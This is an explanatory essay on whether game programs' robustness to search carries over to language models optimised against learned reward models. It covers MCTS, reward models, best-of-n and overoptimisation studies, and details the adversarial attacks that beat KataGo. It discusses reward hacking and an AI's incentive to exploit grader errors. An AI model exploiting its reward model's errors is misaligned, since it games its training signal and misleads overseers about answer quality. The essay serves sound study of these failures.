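# Why the robustness of game search may not carry over to learned reward models

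## How search uses a learned evaluator in games and in language models

Many AI systems make decisions by generating options and choosing among them by score. This process is called search, and a neural network that has learned from examples how to score the options is a learned evaluator. Go and chess programs search through possible moves in this way. Developers of language models do much the same with possible answers, using scores from a reward model, a network trained on the preferences of people or other AI systems.

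Every learned evaluator makes mistakes, so a search for high-scoring options will find some that are overrated along with some that are good. This worries AI safety researchers because, for many tasks, developers have no better way than a reward model to define a good answer during training. Yet game programs search very hard against an imperfect network and play better as a result, and some people infer from this that strong search over an imperfect evaluator is not dangerous in general. How well that inference applies to language models trained with reward models depends on how similar the two systems are.

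The split between search and evaluation is about as old as computer chess. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces it to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue, which beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the same two parts, and human experts designed and tuned its evaluation. In DeepMind's AlphaZero, presented in 2017, a neural network learned the evaluation from the program's own games.

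### Search and training in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with no built-in knowledge of the games beyond their rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network that takes in a board position and has two outputs. The policy output is a probability for each legal move. The value output, v, is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the game's final result, z, which the rules set at −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win.

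To choose a move, the program looks ahead by Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). It grows a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are moves. For each branch, as *AlphaViT* (2024) sets out, it stores the number of visits N, the sum W of the values found below that branch, their mean Q = W/N, and the probability p that the policy gave to the move. One pass through the tree goes like this:

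1. Select. From the root, the program repeatedly takes the move with the highest Q + U, where U is proportional to p/(1 + N). The bonus U is large for moves that the policy favours and the search has hardly tried.
2. Expand. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it, with a branch for each legal move.
3. Evaluate. The network gives the new position a value and gives its moves their probabilities. If the game is already over there, the program uses the actual result instead.
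4. Back up. The program adds the value to W and 1 to N on every branch along the path, switching the sign between the two players, and recomputes Q.

Suppose move A has p = 0.6, nine visits and a mean value of 0.1, while move B has p = 0.3, two visits and a mean value of 0.2. If U is exactly p/(1 + N), A's total is 0.1 + 0.06 = 0.16 and B's is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the next pass goes down B. If that pass goes one step further than before and reaches a position worth −0.4 to the player who is choosing, B's three values sum to zero and its mean falls from 0.2 to 0. B's total is then 0.075, so the following pass goes down A.

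During training, AlphaZero made 800 such passes for every move. It then chose a move at random, with probability proportional to its visit count at the root. In match play, it chose the move with the most visits. To be favored, a move therefore has to keep a high mean value as its visits accumulate, and a high value from a single pass is not enough.

The same search produces the training data. The network starts with random weights and the program plays games against itself, choosing every move for both sides by MCTS. At the end of each game the rules give the final result. For every position in the game the program stores the search's visit shares, π, and that result, z, and then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

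l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The squared term fits the value output to the final result. If the network rated a position at 0.8 and the player to move went on to lose, that position adds a large penalty of (−1 − 0.8)² = 3.24. The sum over moves a fits the policy output to the visit shares, and the last term keeps the network's weights θ small. The adjusted network then guides the search in the next games. For Go, this loop ran for 21 million games.

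Fitting a network to its own search improves it because the visit shares usually favor stronger moves than the raw policy that guided the search. A network that imitates them therefore guides the next search better. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues call the search a policy improvement operator in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the paper on AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo Zero. The results of games played at this higher level also give the value output better targets.

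### Reward models

A summary of a news article has no rules that score it as a win or a loss, but a developer can show people two summaries and ask which is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and found that in some domains people could compare two clips more easily than they could give one a numerical score. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the approach to a large language model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used it to train GPT-3 to follow written instructions, producing InstructGPT.

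The usual way to get from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each output a score r and sets

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

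In a reward model, a neural network computes r. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) started from a language model already trained to write summaries and added a layer that outputs one number for a post and its summary. They trained it to reduce −log sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), averaged over pairs of summaries in which a person preferred a to b. The loss on a pair is 0.13 if the model scores the preferred summary 2 points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores the preferred summary 2 points below.

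Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats a reward model as a proxy and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute utility. The labels can also be unreliable. Two reasonable people may disagree about a pair, and a labeller may reward a confident tone in a wrong answer, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Christiano and colleagues partly accounted for this in their model by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time.

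### Best-of-n and the KL penalty

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n. The language model, called the policy, produces n answers to the same prompt, and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. This doesn't change the policy. Only the order of the scores matters, so rescaling them without changing their order has no effect.

Larger n means harder selection, and KL divergence is the common measure of how hard. It expresses how far the selected outputs have moved from what the policy would produce unselected: take the logarithm of the ratio between an output's new probability and its old one, and average it over the outputs that come through selection. For best-of-n, Stiennon and colleagues give the value as

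KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula comes from ranking outputs by score. An output that scores higher than a fraction F of everything the policy writes beats the other n − 1 samples with probability F^(n−1). It could be any of the n samples, so selection multiplies its probability by n·F^(n−1). The average of log F among selected outputs is −1/n, which gives the formula if there are no ties. The divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n, from about 1.8 at n = 16 to only about 5.9 at n = 1,000.

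Reinforcement learning changes the policy instead. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. After many rounds the policy can end up far from where it started, and for that reason Ziegler and colleagues, like Stiennon and colleagues after them, trained on a reduced reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

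Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy being trained and ρ the policy before training. The subtracted term is called the KL penalty because its average is β times the KL divergence between π and ρ. With β = 0.1, an answer that training has made 150 times more probable loses about 0.5 from its score. Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty, including that it keeps the policy's outputs varied and holds the policy near the range of text in which the reward model is valid.

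The policy that maximises this penalised reward multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. At β = 1, an answer that scores 2 points higher than another gains a factor of about 7 over it. At β = 0.1, the factor is close to 500 million. Lowering β in training therefore shifts probability towards higher-scoring answers, as raising n does in best-of-n. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) instead maximises the expected score while keeping the policy's KL divergence below a fixed limit.

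AlphaZero's search has a similar constraint. The bonus U favors moves to which the policy network assigns high probability, and *Dual Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) cites a proof by Grill and colleagues that choosing moves in this way amounts to raising the expected value while limiting the change from the policy network. This interpretation assumes that the value network is accurate. Both systems therefore have such a constraint, so it can't by itself explain a difference between them.

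### Goodhart's law and the highest of several noisy scores

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives the example of IBM, which once paid programmers by the line of code. Paying this way makes the number of lines a worse guide to useful work. For reward models, the measure is the proxy reward, which is the score that search pushes up. The gold reward is the standard by which people really judge the outcome. Overoptimisation is the range in which more search raises the proxy reward but lowers the gold reward.

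Lambert explains in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* that a policy can get better at earning the reward model's score, even on new prompts, while users like its answers less. This over-optimization differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones.

Part of the trouble arises even without neural networks. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that someone who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is right on average, because choosing the maximum favours overestimates. In their example, quoted in the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the estimates are −0.7, 0.2 and 1.1, the chooser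 takes the third option, expects 1.1 and gets 0. Over many repetitions, the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

The expected disappointment grows with the number of options. With ten worthless options the highest estimate averages about 1.5, with a hundred about 2.5, and with a thousand about 3.2. The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm in their correction to the original article.

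The chooser in the example is disappointed but loses nothing, because every option was worth 0. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works out the case where the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and noise are both normally distributed. The expected gold reward then rises with the proxy reward, at a rate equal to the gold reward's share of the total variance. If the gold reward and noise have equal variance, an output with a proxy reward 2 above average has an expected gold reward 1 above average. Under these assumptions, the output with the highest proxy reward also has the highest expected gold reward, so more search never lowers the expected gold reward.

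Picking the option with the highest estimate can hurt when the evaluator is much less reliable about some options than about others. An example on Arbital has five actions worth 10 dollars each, with estimates that are off by about 2 dollars, and five actions that each lose 20 dollars, with estimates that are off by about 100. The highest of the ten estimates belongs to a losing action roughly nine times in ten. Picking the highest estimate in effect selects for the least reliable ones. A reward model is likely to be least reliable on text unlike anything in its training comparisons, which is why the KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point.

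AlphaZero's way of combining scores partly protects it from evaluation errors. Older chess programs use minimax, which takes the best score for one side and then the best for the other at alternating levels of the tree. Silver and colleagues argue in the AlphaZero paper that this carries the largest errors up to the root. MCTS averages over all the positions it visited below a move, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. This protection is limited because the search still mostly visits moves whose average is already high, and an error shared by all the positions below a move doesn't average out.

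The optimizer's curse should therefore apply to some degree to both systems, because each chooses by the scores of an imperfect network. AlphaZero's value output predicts a result that the rules will later determine, while a reward model's score is itself the objective, but in both cases a larger search has more chances to find an overestimate. Even so, a Go or chess program usually plays better with more time to search, whereas selecting more strongly by a reward model's score can make a language model's answers worse.

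## The argument for optimism from AlphaZero, and how robust game programs are

The inference from game programs to reward models has two premises and a conclusion:

- P1: Game search optimises hard against an imperfect learned evaluator, and the evaluator's errors do not ruin it.
- P2: A reward model under search is the same kind of case.
- C: So search over reward models need not be ruinous.

P1 alone refutes the claim that strong search over an imperfect evaluator always ends badly, because one counterexample is enough. Without P2 it has no bearing on reward models. The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, since something that need not be ruinous can still be ruinous most of the time. People who cite AlphaZero may have different conclusions in mind, and five of them are worth keeping apart:

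1. An imperfect evaluator can support strong search.
2. More search is not harmful as such.
3. Further training can remove the errors that search finds.
4. Good average play implies good worst-case play.
5. Search over preference-trained reward models is safe.

AlphaZero's results establish inference 1 for board games. Inference 2 needs evidence on how play changes with the amount of search, inference 3 on retraining, and inference 4 on how a program performs against its worst-case opponent. Inference 5 concerns domains outside games, so it needs P2 and much more.

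It is easier to find descriptions of the bolder inferences than defenses of them. Silver and colleagues argued that AlphaZero plays extremely well, and made no claim about reward models. In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) write that some people assumed AI systems would lose their vulnerabilities once they became capable enough. That assumption is close to inference 4, but they don't name anyone who held it. No one seems to have published a clear argument for inference 5 based on game programs.

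There were good reasons to believe inference 4 about Go, however, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) mentions two. First, idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows such a strategy can expect at least the value of the game against any opponent. Second, earlier work had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A will usually beat C. If so, a program that beats every professional shouldn't lose to a player that beginners can beat.

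### Planners that find their evaluator's errors

Many AI safety researchers start from the opposite expectation. A planner that picks the plan with the highest score tends to pick an overrated one, an effect called the optimizer's curse. An attacker trying to fool the planner's value function would look for the same plan, so the planner's search is in effect an attack on its own value function, even though nobody designed it as one.

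Gleave and colleagues apply this reasoning to proposals in which a "helper AI" scores the main AI's work. They argue that if the helper has exploitable errors, the main AI gets a higher rating by exploiting them than by doing the task. The alignment researcher Alex Turner makes the related point in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* that an AI that aims at high grades has an incentive to search for errors in the grading procedure that raise its grade.

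AlphaZero works even though its search looks for moves leading to positions its value network rates highly. If every planner of this kind ended up at its evaluator's worst errors, giving AlphaZero more time would make it play worse. P1 is therefore a real objection to the claim that all such planners do this. It does not refute the narrower claim that a planner exploits the errors that its search can reach and that nothing corrects before it chooses. How much harm this causes depends on the system, including how common large errors are and what else limits the search.

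Turner is optimistic for a different reason, which doesn't rely on P2. He agrees that an agent which cares only about a grader's output is dangerous, and he thinks approaches that depend on a grader without exploitable errors are doomed. But he thinks developers don't need such a grader. He gives the example of an agent that cares only about how many diamonds an extremely smart person would think a plan produces, and argues that this agent doesn't care about diamonds at all. A well-designed agent would aim at the diamonds themselves, and Turner finds it easy to describe plausible ways of training one that don't require a robust objective.

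On this view, developers can still use imperfect grades as feedback during training, as long as the finished agent doesn't search for the plan with the highest grade. One objection is that the feedback includes the grader's errors. If the grader overrates blue diamonds, training reinforces whatever produced blue ones, and a capable agent might later start painting diamonds blue. The natural reply is that training reinforces only what the agent actually did, so errors it never encountered don't affect its behaviour. Both points seem right, so the size of the problem depends on how many of the grader's errors the agent encounters during training.

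Turner's optimism applies better to some uses of a reward model than to others. He and the essayist Gwern Branwen disagree about what AlphaZero optimises, but best-of-n clearly optimises the reward model's score. The developer picks the highest-scoring output, regardless of what the language model was optimising for when it produced that output.

### More search makes Go programs stronger

The first half of P1, that the evaluator is imperfect, is clearly true. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) reports that AlphaZero's policy and value outputs contradict each other in many states. If the policy output assigns a high probability to a move that the value output rates as losing, at least one of them is wrong.

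The best evidence that search works despite such errors comes from KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu released in 2019. KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does, and was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues studied it. They measured how its playing strength changed with the number of visits, which is how many positions the search examines before each move. Strength rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of visits doubled.

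Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's network without search plays like a weak professional, with an Elo rating of about 2,738 on a scale where the best human had 3,845. Eight visits per move add about 325 points, enough to win about 87% of games against the version without search. At 512 visits the gain is about 1,762 points, or almost 200 for each doubling, and the rating of 4,500 is far above any human's. The absolute ratings are rough because the team had to link KataGo to human players through a chain of matches between other programs, but the upward trend doesn't depend on that chain.

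In chess endgames where perfect play is known, Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, finds more of the best moves when it searches deeper. In some positions, its network picks the right move without search, but a small search makes the program switch to a wrong one. These are exceptions to a strong general trend, so inference 2, that more search is not harmful in itself, holds up well for games.

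All of this concerns average play, though, mostly against programs of the same kind. Even a very large error has almost no effect on an Elo rating if it occurs in a type of position that rarely arises.

### Training an opponent against a frozen program

To find a program's worst case, one has to find the opponent that does best against it. Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, use the fact that if one player never changes, the other faces an ordinary single-player problem. The frozen player becomes part of the environment, and reinforcement learning can search for the best response to it. The measure of how badly the frozen player can do is its exploitability:

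exploitability(π) = max over σ of u(σ, π) − u*

Here π is the frozen player's policy, σ is the opponent's, u(σ, π) is the opponent's average result (+1 for a win and −1 for a loss), and u* is the result the opponent could expect if both sides played perfectly. If each player plays each colour equally often, u* is 0. If the opponent then wins 97% of its games, the frozen player's exploitability is at least 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94, out of a maximum of 1. This is a lower bound because training may not have found the best opponent.

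Wang and colleagues call their version of this method victim-play. KataGo is the victim, and its network stays frozen. The adversary is a much smaller network that starts from random weights and learns from games against KataGo. Like any other player, it can only place stones or pass. During its search it can query KataGo's network for its output on any position, but it has no access to the network's weights. The adversary trains only on positions where it was its own turn to move, so that it learns to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

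The adversary also needs a different kind of tree search. Ordinary MCTS picks the opponent's moves using the searcher's own policy and values, which makes sense in self-play because both players are the same program. Adversarial MCTS picks the adversary's moves in the usual way but samples KataGo's moves from KataGo's policy network.

Suppose an adversary playing KataGo considers a move that sets a trap. If KataGo finds the right reply, the adversary is certain to lose (−1), and after any other reply it is certain to win (+1). An ordinary search that has found the right reply assumes the opponent will play it, so it values the trap at close to −1 and would reject the move. If KataGo's policy network gives the right reply a probability of only 5%, adversarial MCTS values the trap at 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, because the move wins 19 times in 20 against this opponent.

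Sampling from the policy network predicts KataGo's moves accurately only when KataGo plays without search. Another variant runs KataGo's whole search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree, which multiplies the compute required by KataGo's number of visits.

An adversary that starts with random weights loses every game against a strong player and has little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a later version once the adversary was winning more than half its games. After reaching the strongest network, they raised that network's visits in steps, from none to 131,072 per move.

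### The passing exploit and the cyclic exploit

Their first adversary beat KataGo's strongest network in 99.9% of games when the network played without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won without playing good Go. It secured one corner of the board, left KataGo the rest, and scattered a few weak stones around KataGo's area. KataGo could easily have captured these stones but passed first, and the adversary then passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules in use, an empty region counts only if it borders stones of a single colour, so the stray stones kept most of KataGo's territory from counting.

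Some Go players doubted that this was a real exploit, because two humans would have agreed that the stray stones were dead. But KataGo had trained under these rules among others, and Wang and colleagues had switched off its optional features for human-style play. Its value network was also badly wrong about the outcome. In a sample of 250 games, it put KataGo's chance of winning above 99.5% after KataGo's last move, but KataGo won 1.2% of them. The adversary's value network put the adversary's chance of winning at 98.6%, which was almost exactly right, so these positions are not inherently hard for a neural network to judge.

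A hard-coded rule against passing too early stopped this adversary completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary the same way against KataGo with the rule in place, and found the cyclic exploit. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's value network puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

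The two exploits differ greatly in how they respond to search by KataGo:

| Exploit | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Passing | no search | 99.9% |
| Passing | 8 | 87.8% |
| Passing | 16 | 8% |
| Passing | 32 or more | about 0% |
| Cyclic | no search | 100% |
| Cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Cyclic | 1 million | 82% |
| Cyclic | 10 million | 72% |

At 8 and 16 visits, the passing adversary reached these rates only with the variant of its search that uses more compute. With the other variant, it won only 15% of games at 8 visits. *Pass attack*, a page on the project's website, describes 8 visits per move as about the limit of what this adversary can exploit.

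With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans in normal play, and 10 million visits can take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The cyclic adversary used 600 visits throughout, and training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo and less than 2% as many games. The figures for 1 million and 10 million visits come from only 50 games each, so the true rate behind the 72% could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Wang and colleagues also ran up to 1,024 searches in parallel to finish those games in a reasonable time, which usually makes a program somewhat weaker for the same number of visits. Even allowing for both qualifications, KataGo did far worse than it should have, since it ought to beat a beginner every time.

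A little search defeats the passing exploit but not the cyclic one because the passing exploit is only two moves from the end of the game. If KataGo's search tries a pass and then the adversary's pass, it reaches a finished game, where the rules determine the result and the network's mistaken estimate is no longer used. The capture in the cyclic exploit is further ahead, with many plausible alternatives to explore along the way, and until the search reaches it, the network still rates the ring as safe. Averaging in MCTS doesn't help, because the network makes the same error in nearly all the positions below the move.

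More search helps KataGo against the cyclic exploit. The adversary's falling win rates don't quite prove this, because its model of KataGo also becomes less accurate as KataGo searches more. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a separate test. For each of ten games KataGo had lost, a Go expert on the team picked out the last position from which it could still have won. With the original 1,600 visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten positions. With 5,000 visits it found a winning move in two of them, and with 500,000 visits it did so in eight of them.

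That test used games played by an early version of the adversary. After more training against versions of KataGo that searched more, the adversary set deeper traps. KataGo's decisive mistake came 8.4 moves before the capture on average, up from 6.4. In five positions from games against KataGo at 1 million visits, KataGo didn't find the right move even with a billion visits. Extra search makes KataGo more robust, as inference 2 suggests, but an opponent trained against it can undo part of that gain.

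### Strong programs that lose to weak players

The cyclic adversary is a poor Go player. A Go novice who co-wrote the paper beat it, and in more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about beginner level. Humans beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats every human who plays normally. The transitivity that seemed to support inference 4 therefore fails at the highest level of play.

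People can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 out of 15 against the top-ranked KataGo bot on the same server, with no help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other programs have the same weakness. The adversary had never trained against the superhuman programs Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, but it won 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against them. Human players have since used the cyclic attack to beat both programs consistently.

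Timbers and colleagues found something similar at DeepMind, with an exact replica of AlphaZero playing at 800 visits per move. They trained two versions of the program. The value network in the first learned from final results, as in the original, while the one in the second learned from its own later estimates. The second version was stronger on average, winning about 77% of games between the two, but weaker in the worst case. An opponent trained to exploit it won about 40% of the time, compared with about 20% for the first version.

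When Timbers and colleagues gradually raised the number of visits during training, as Wang and colleagues did, their opponent's win rate rose to around 90%. Wang and colleagues cite the same work as reporting win rates of 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. They also estimate that this AlphaZero was between the level of the top 300 humans and slightly superhuman, which makes it weaker than the program they attacked.

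Inference 4 is therefore false for Go, at least for programs of this type. Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and a chess program might do better. The evidence does not settle Inference 3, that further training can remove such errors. Retraining KataGo on ring positions stopped the original adversary but failed against a retrained one.

### One's own search and an opponent's search

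KataGo's own search makes it stronger and the adversary's search defeats it, even though both use the same flawed network, because the flaw matters far more often in games against the adversary. An error's effect on a program's results is roughly the probability of reaching a position where the error matters, multiplied by how much it hurts the program's results from there. Large rings rarely come up in ordinary games. If such a ring decided one game in 10,000 and KataGo always lost that game, the error would make KataGo lose 0.01% of its games. The adversary creates a large ring in nearly every game, so the same error makes KataGo lose nearly all of them.

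P1 can therefore mean two things. A program is robust to its own search if it plays better when it looks further ahead with its own network. It is robust to an opponent's search if it still plays well against an opponent trained specifically to reach the positions it misjudges. The evidence from AlphaZero and KataGo strongly supports P1 for a program's own search, but Wang and colleagues showed that P1 fails for an opponent's search.

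A language model trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model is much like the adversary. The reward model usually stays frozen while the policy trains for many rounds. When the policy gives a kind of answer that the reward model overrates, training makes it more likely to give that kind of answer again, including on other prompts. The policy can therefore learn to regularly exploit an error it first found by chance, much as capturing rings became the adversary's standard way to win.

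Best-of-n is closer to a game program's search. It picks an answer separately for each prompt and doesn't change the language model, so nothing it finds carries over to the next prompt. A very large n could still turn up an answer that the reward model badly overrates, but the language model wouldn't have learned to produce more of them.

The comparison with the adversary is too pessimistic in some respects. A beginner-level player can beat KataGo only when KataGo makes mistakes, so almost all of the adversary's training pushed it towards causing those mistakes. A language model is not competing against its reward model. Good answers usually score well, and for a while the easiest way to raise the score may be to write better answers. The KL penalty also keeps the policy near its starting point, whereas the adversary started from random weights and could develop a style of play that no competent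 player would recognise.

The comparison with Go is too optimistic in another respect. The adversary had to win under the rules of Go, so KataGo's overestimate of its own position brought the adversary no reward until it captured the ring. A policy trained on a reward model receives the mistaken score directly as its reward, so it can gain from errors that would be useless to a Go player because no sequence of moves leads from them to a win.

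## What happens when search is run against a reward model

KataGo gets steadily stronger as it searches more. It is harder to measure whether a language model's answers improve with stronger selection by a reward model, because people would have to judge thousands of answers at each strength of selection. Gao and colleagues avoided this by using a large reward model in place of human judges.

### Gold reward rises, then falls

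This gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. Gao and colleagues used it to label the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and scored its answers with the gold model.

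As they optimised harder, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and later fell. Two formulas fit the gold reward well, where d is the square root of the KL divergence:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the policy without selection. Gao and colleagues fitted α and β to their results. In the best-of-n formula, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at the start, and β sets how soon it stops rising. This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. They chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted a run up to n = 60,000.

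Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25. These values are invented, but they show the shape of the best-of-n curve:

| Samples n | KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, or about 147 samples. Sixteen samples give 90% of the gain at the peak, and going past the peak to 1,000 samples loses only 5% of it. Best-of-n overoptimises slowly because each further step in d takes many times more samples. If β were lowered to 0.125, the gold reward would keep rising until n reached 24 million, and no realistic test would find the decline.

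In the experiment, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so larger reward models tolerated more optimisation. More training comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

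Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so d is a poor way to compare the two methods. They look more alike when compared at equal proxy reward, though reinforcement learning reaches a higher peak gold reward. Adding a KL penalty didn't raise the gold reward at a given divergence and had the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

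Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the fall, so Gao and colleagues suspect that the errors get worse as selection moves away from the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

Some newer methods train the policy directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports overoptimisation in these methods too, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. The formula for reinforcement learning fits those results, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fits them about as well. The exact form of the curve is therefore less certain than the fact that it rises and then falls.

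### How much more preference data helps

Aouad and colleagues returned to this experiment in 2026 with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the gold reward at the best n for each proxy. This peak grew in line with the square root of log M.

Growth is this slow in their model because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data can't be used to identify anything better than the best of those. The best of m normally distributed values lies about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean, which rises very little as m grows.

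By their formula, repeating the gain from increasing 600 comparisons to 300,000 would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. A formula in plain log M fits the smallest proxy almost as well and gives 150 million. Either way, buying more labels of the same kind is an expensive way to allow more search. The trend held even when simulated noise flipped a third of the labels.

### Errors at the top of the ranking

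The success of best-of-n depends on how good the answers near the top of the proxy's ranking are. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe this with a curve Q(u), the average gold reward of answers that score higher than a fraction u of what the policy writes. The expected gold reward of best-of-n is then

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du

where n·u^(n−1) is the probability density of the winner's position in the ranking. With 64 samples, the winner comes from the top 1% nearly half the time.

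Suppose a reward model ranks answers perfectly, with gold rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1, except that the answers it puts in the top 1% have a gold reward of 0.2. It would agree with the gold standard on about 98% of random pairs. But the expected gold reward from best-of-n would peak at 0.83 with 11 samples, and with 100 samples it would be no better than from picking an answer at random.

A fault in the top 1% has little effect until n approaches 100, and one in the top 0.1% has little until n approaches 1,000, so Gui and colleagues advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the largest n tested. In their theory, the gold reward keeps rising if the errors are normally distributed with constant size, but eventually returns to the average of unselected answers if they are heavy-tailed.

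A test of how common such faults are covered 13 reward models and five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per prompt. Answers were judged by their correctness, not by a gold model. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, answers in the top eighth of the scores were correct at least as often as the average answer. The other six combinations all involved one programming task. With one reward model on that task, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and had fallen 6 percentage points by n = 32. Three others lowered accuracy from the start, by 8 to 17 points at n = 32, and one of these was Nemotron-340B, by far the largest of the four.

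Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, also found a decline in mathematics. They sampled up to 512 answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and again used correctness as the gold standard. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems, accuracy rose and then fell with every reward model they tried. With their main one, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and dropped to 71.5% at 512 answers. On BigBench-Hard, which consists of difficult reasoning problems mostly outside mathematics, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

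Gui and colleagues got a different result when they had four reward models choose among up to 256 answers to GSM8K and harder mathematics problems. When the reward models saw both question and answer, as they normally would, performance did not clearly decline for any of them as the number of answers grew. Two of the four had 4 and 8 billion parameters, while those Yu and colleagues compared had about 1 billion or fewer. This fits the effect of size that Gao and colleagues found, but the policies also differed, so size may not be the whole explanation.

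### Stopping earlier and avoiding unusual answers

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, argue that as n grows, the gold reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. If so, a developer could avoid the later decline by stopping at the first peak. Gui and colleagues prove a more careful version, in which V(n) can't turn more often than Q(u) does. A reward model that goes wrong, recovers and goes wrong again along its ranking could therefore produce a second peak.

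Khalaf and colleagues call choosing a stopping point hedging. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the n beyond which gold reward stops increasing. It can also tune soft best-of-n, which draws one of the n answers at random with probability proportional to exp(λr), where r is the answer's proxy score. At λ = 0 the proxy score has no influence, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. A moderate λ lets the developer sample many answers without always taking the top-scoring one.

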